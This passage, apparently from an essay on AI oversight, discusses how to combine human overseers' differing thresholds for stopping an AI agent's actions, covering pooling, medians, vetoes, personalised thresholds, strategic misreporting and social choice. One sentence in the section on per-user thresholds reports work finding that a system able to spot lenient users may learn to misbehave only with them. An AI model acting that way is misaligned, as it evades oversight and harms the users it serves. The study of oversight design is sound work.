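### Different costs and different exposure to harm

Even overseers who agree about every fact can have good reasons for different thresholds. A threshold of 0 may be right for a user who runs a coding agent on a hospital's records, and a threshold of 2 for a user who runs it on a test machine that resets every night. An agent trained to a common threshold of 1 would be too careless for the first user and would ask the second for permission too often.

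Users' thresholds differ partly because their cases differ. Deleting a patient's file is worse than deleting a test file, and a developer who records what kind of machine the agent is working on can treat this as a difference in seriousness. Once that is accounted for, the users' thresholds may be much closer together. Some differences will persist, because people weigh the same loss against the same delay differently.

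Whether a common standard is appropriate depends largely on who bears the harm. If an agent might delete its own user's photographs, the user can reasonably decide how much risk to take. A safety driver is less entitled to decide how many near misses to tolerate, because pedestrians bear much of the risk and had no part in choosing the driver. Customers are in the same position when a lenient employee lets an agent handle their data.

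Giving extra weight to the people who would suffer most requires more information than many datasets contain. Halpern and colleagues compare an option that is worth 2 to everyone with one that is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness would choose the first. If each person makes only one comparison, a developer can't tell the two options apart, because an indifferent population and an evenly divided one both produce a 50–50 result. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough. A developer must therefore know which judgments came from the same person, even if the goal is to respect people's differences rather than remove them.

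### An unadjusted pool takes a side too

If a developer leaves the data alone because of these objections, the pooled signal will still reflect some standard, and staffing will determine which one.

Suppose each of the three overseers handles a random third of the cases. Together they stop 23% of cases, the same share as a single overseer with a threshold of 0.75. If the strict overseer takes extra shifts and handles half of the cases, while the others handle a quarter each, the pooled rate rises to 30%, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.54. The change in the rota has made the standard stricter, although no overseer has changed their threshold and nobody has decided that the agent should be more careful.

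Reward models settle disagreements in a similar way. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda count behind the usual method tends to favour responses most people find acceptable over those some love and others hate. That may be a sensible compromise, but few developers have consciously chosen it.

This reply establishes only that leaving the data alone isn't neutral. It doesn't justify subtracting every difference.

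### Four ways to combine what remains

One approach is to estimate how serious each case is, after correcting for how strict each overseer is, and then apply an openly chosen threshold. If the developer sets the threshold at 1, the agent must ask permission for 159 of every 1,000 actions, and at 0.5 it must ask for 309. Guerdan and colleagues similarly treat the cut-off for calling a comment toxic as a policy decision. This approach keeps staffing changes from shifting the standard and uses every overseer's judgments, including the lenient one's. But it works only if overseers judge overlapping or randomly assigned cases and a single scale fits everyone. It also gives the developer, who may gain from a more permissive agent, sole control over the threshold.

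If the overseers should have a say in the threshold, the developer can use the median of theirs, which is 1. No single extreme overseer can move it far. It would also win a majority vote against any other threshold if everyone prefers thresholds closer to their own. The middling and lenient overseers would choose it over 0, and the middling and strict ones would choose it over 2. But the median ignores how much each person has at stake. If the strict overseer is the only one whose data the agent could destroy, the other two will outvote them every time. The developer still has to decide whose thresholds count.

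For irreversible harm, a developer may prefer to let any single overseer veto an action. This prevents an overseer who notices something the others missed from being outvoted. But as the panel grows, so does the chance that someone objects by mistake. Suppose every overseer has a d′ of 2 and the lenient threshold of 2, and their errors are independent.

| Overseers, any of whom can veto | Bad cases stopped | Acceptable cases stopped |
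|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 88% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 21% |

Stopping a fifth of all acceptable actions would make most agents useless, so a veto should cover only a short list of actions, such as sending money or deleting data that has no backup. The developer also has to apply the veto to the original interventions, before a rater model adjusts them. If the model discounts the strict overseer's objections because that person objects often, the veto no longer protects anyone.

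Finally, each user or context can have its own threshold. This allows for differences in exposure and taste, so that someone using a disposable test machine isn't subject to precautions meant for a hospital. But it requires enough data about each user, and a system that can tell which users are lenient may learn to misbehave only with them, as Williams and colleagues found. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised models may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

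Conitzer and colleagues compare having separate AI systems for different groups to splitting up a dinner party because some people want Chinese food and others Indian. Splitting up spares the minority a meal they would dislike, but it may divide people unnecessarily. A government whose system affects all its citizens can't easily run two, and several AI systems with different goals might come into conflict.

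Some ways of preserving disagreement work for text but not for actions. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that show the user several answers or pick at random among models that represent different views. Picking at random can make a model's poems more varied, but it is a poor way to decide on an action such as deleting a database.

A developer could combine these approaches by letting users set their own thresholds for harm to themselves, imposing a common limit on harm to others, and reserving the veto for a few irreversible actions. For all three, the developer would still need estimates of seriousness that don't depend on which overseer was watching.

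### Overseers who exaggerate

Once overseers know that their interventions shape the system, they may exaggerate. Suppose the developer asks the three overseers for their thresholds and uses the average. Honest answers of 0, 1 and 2 average to 1. If the strict overseer says −3 instead of 0, the average falls to 0, which is the threshold that overseer wanted. The lenient overseer can raise the average in the same way.

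| Thresholds the overseers report | Mean | Median | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (honest) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −3, 1, 2 (strict overseer exaggerates) | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 0, 1, 5 (lenient overseer exaggerates) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The median doesn't move in either case. The strict overseer could change it only by reporting a threshold above 1, which would push it further from their own. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has one ideal point on the line and likes an outcome less the further it lies from that point in either direction. Using the strictest threshold is also strategyproof then. The strict overseer could get −3 by asking for it, but would rather have 0.

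The condition can fail. Suppose the strict overseer most prefers a threshold of 0, because they can sit at the screen and check nearly everything. Their second choice is 2, which would let them do other work, and they like 1 least because the agent would keep interrupting them. Honestly reporting 0 would make the median 1, their worst outcome, so they do better by reporting 2, which makes the median 2, their second choice.

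Overseers usually reveal their thresholds through what they stop, so exaggerating in every case is easy to notice. To pass for someone with a threshold of −3, the strict overseer would have to stop 99.9% of cases. A rater model would then give those stops almost no weight, because someone with that threshold stops nearly everything. Exaggerating only about deletions would be harder to detect, because the data would look much the same as if the overseer had special knowledge about deletions. The developer would again have to check outcomes.

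In training from human feedback, people influence many features of behaviour at once. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can manipulate existing methods for combining their preferences. In one example, two people rate two actions on two features, and each person cares about only one feature. The first action is worth 1/2 to each person. The second is worth 3/4 to the first person and nothing to the other. If both report honestly, the system picks the first action because its total value is higher. But if the first person pretends to dislike the other person's favourite feature, the two reports about that feature cancel out, and the system picks the second action.

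They also prove that full protection against this limits the benefit a method can guarantee. With k people, any fully strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, however much data it has. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which such a method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. With three overseers, a developer who insisted on full protection might get only a third of the possible benefit.

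Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection against lying. Their method estimates each person's preferences separately, along with the uncertainty in the estimates. It takes the median across people for each feature of behaviour, then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. If each person makes n comparisons and there are d features, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so collecting four times as many comparisons from each person halves it.

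The guarantee needs strong assumptions. People's preferences must be weighted sums of known features, and the developer must be able to adjust each feature independently, for example by making the agent more careful about deletions without changing how it handles outside requests. The bound on how far the result falls short of the best policy is, up to constants and logarithms,

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n).

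Adding people shrinks the first part but increases the second. Going from 10 people to 40 would halve the first part, but each person would have to make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing. A company with hundreds of overseers who each intervene a few times a month has far less data than that, so checking for unusual patterns in what people stop is probably a more practical defence.

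### Should overseers vote on the standard?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should make these decisions with the help of social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences and judgments. The field covers who should give feedback, what form it should take, and how to combine it. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several responses to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before training. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, and the developer combines the predicted ratings of a representative population. The second method could correct for an unrepresentative group of overseers if the predictions are good.

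The theory doesn't determine which rule to use, however. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options, and three respected voting rules each put a different option first. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions unless it follows one person. This difficulty doesn't arise when thresholds lie on a single scale and preferences are single-peaked, so it is useful in practice to find out whether the overseers share a scale.

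Halpern and colleagues support the approach but point out two ways in which training a model differs from an election. First, voters choose among a few known candidates, whereas a reward model has to generalise from a small sample of comparisons to new responses, new prompts and people who never took part. Second, the trained system's behaviour is what ultimately matters, and strong optimisation can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. A fair rule for scoring responses may therefore still produce a system that ignores a minority.

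*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2025) makes a more fundamental criticism. It argues that AI systems should not aim to satisfy people's preferences, however they are combined, but should follow standards suited to their role, such as that of a general assistant, negotiated by the people with a stake in the system. This fits many kinds of oversight better than an election does. A company hires safety drivers and reviewers to apply a standard on behalf of others, and they are rarely a fair sample of the people the system could harm. Once those people have helped to set the standard, a reviewer's habit of stopping too much or too little is a departure from it, and the developer has a good reason to remove that habit from the data. Personal agents are different, because the user who oversees the agent is also the person it is supposed to serve.
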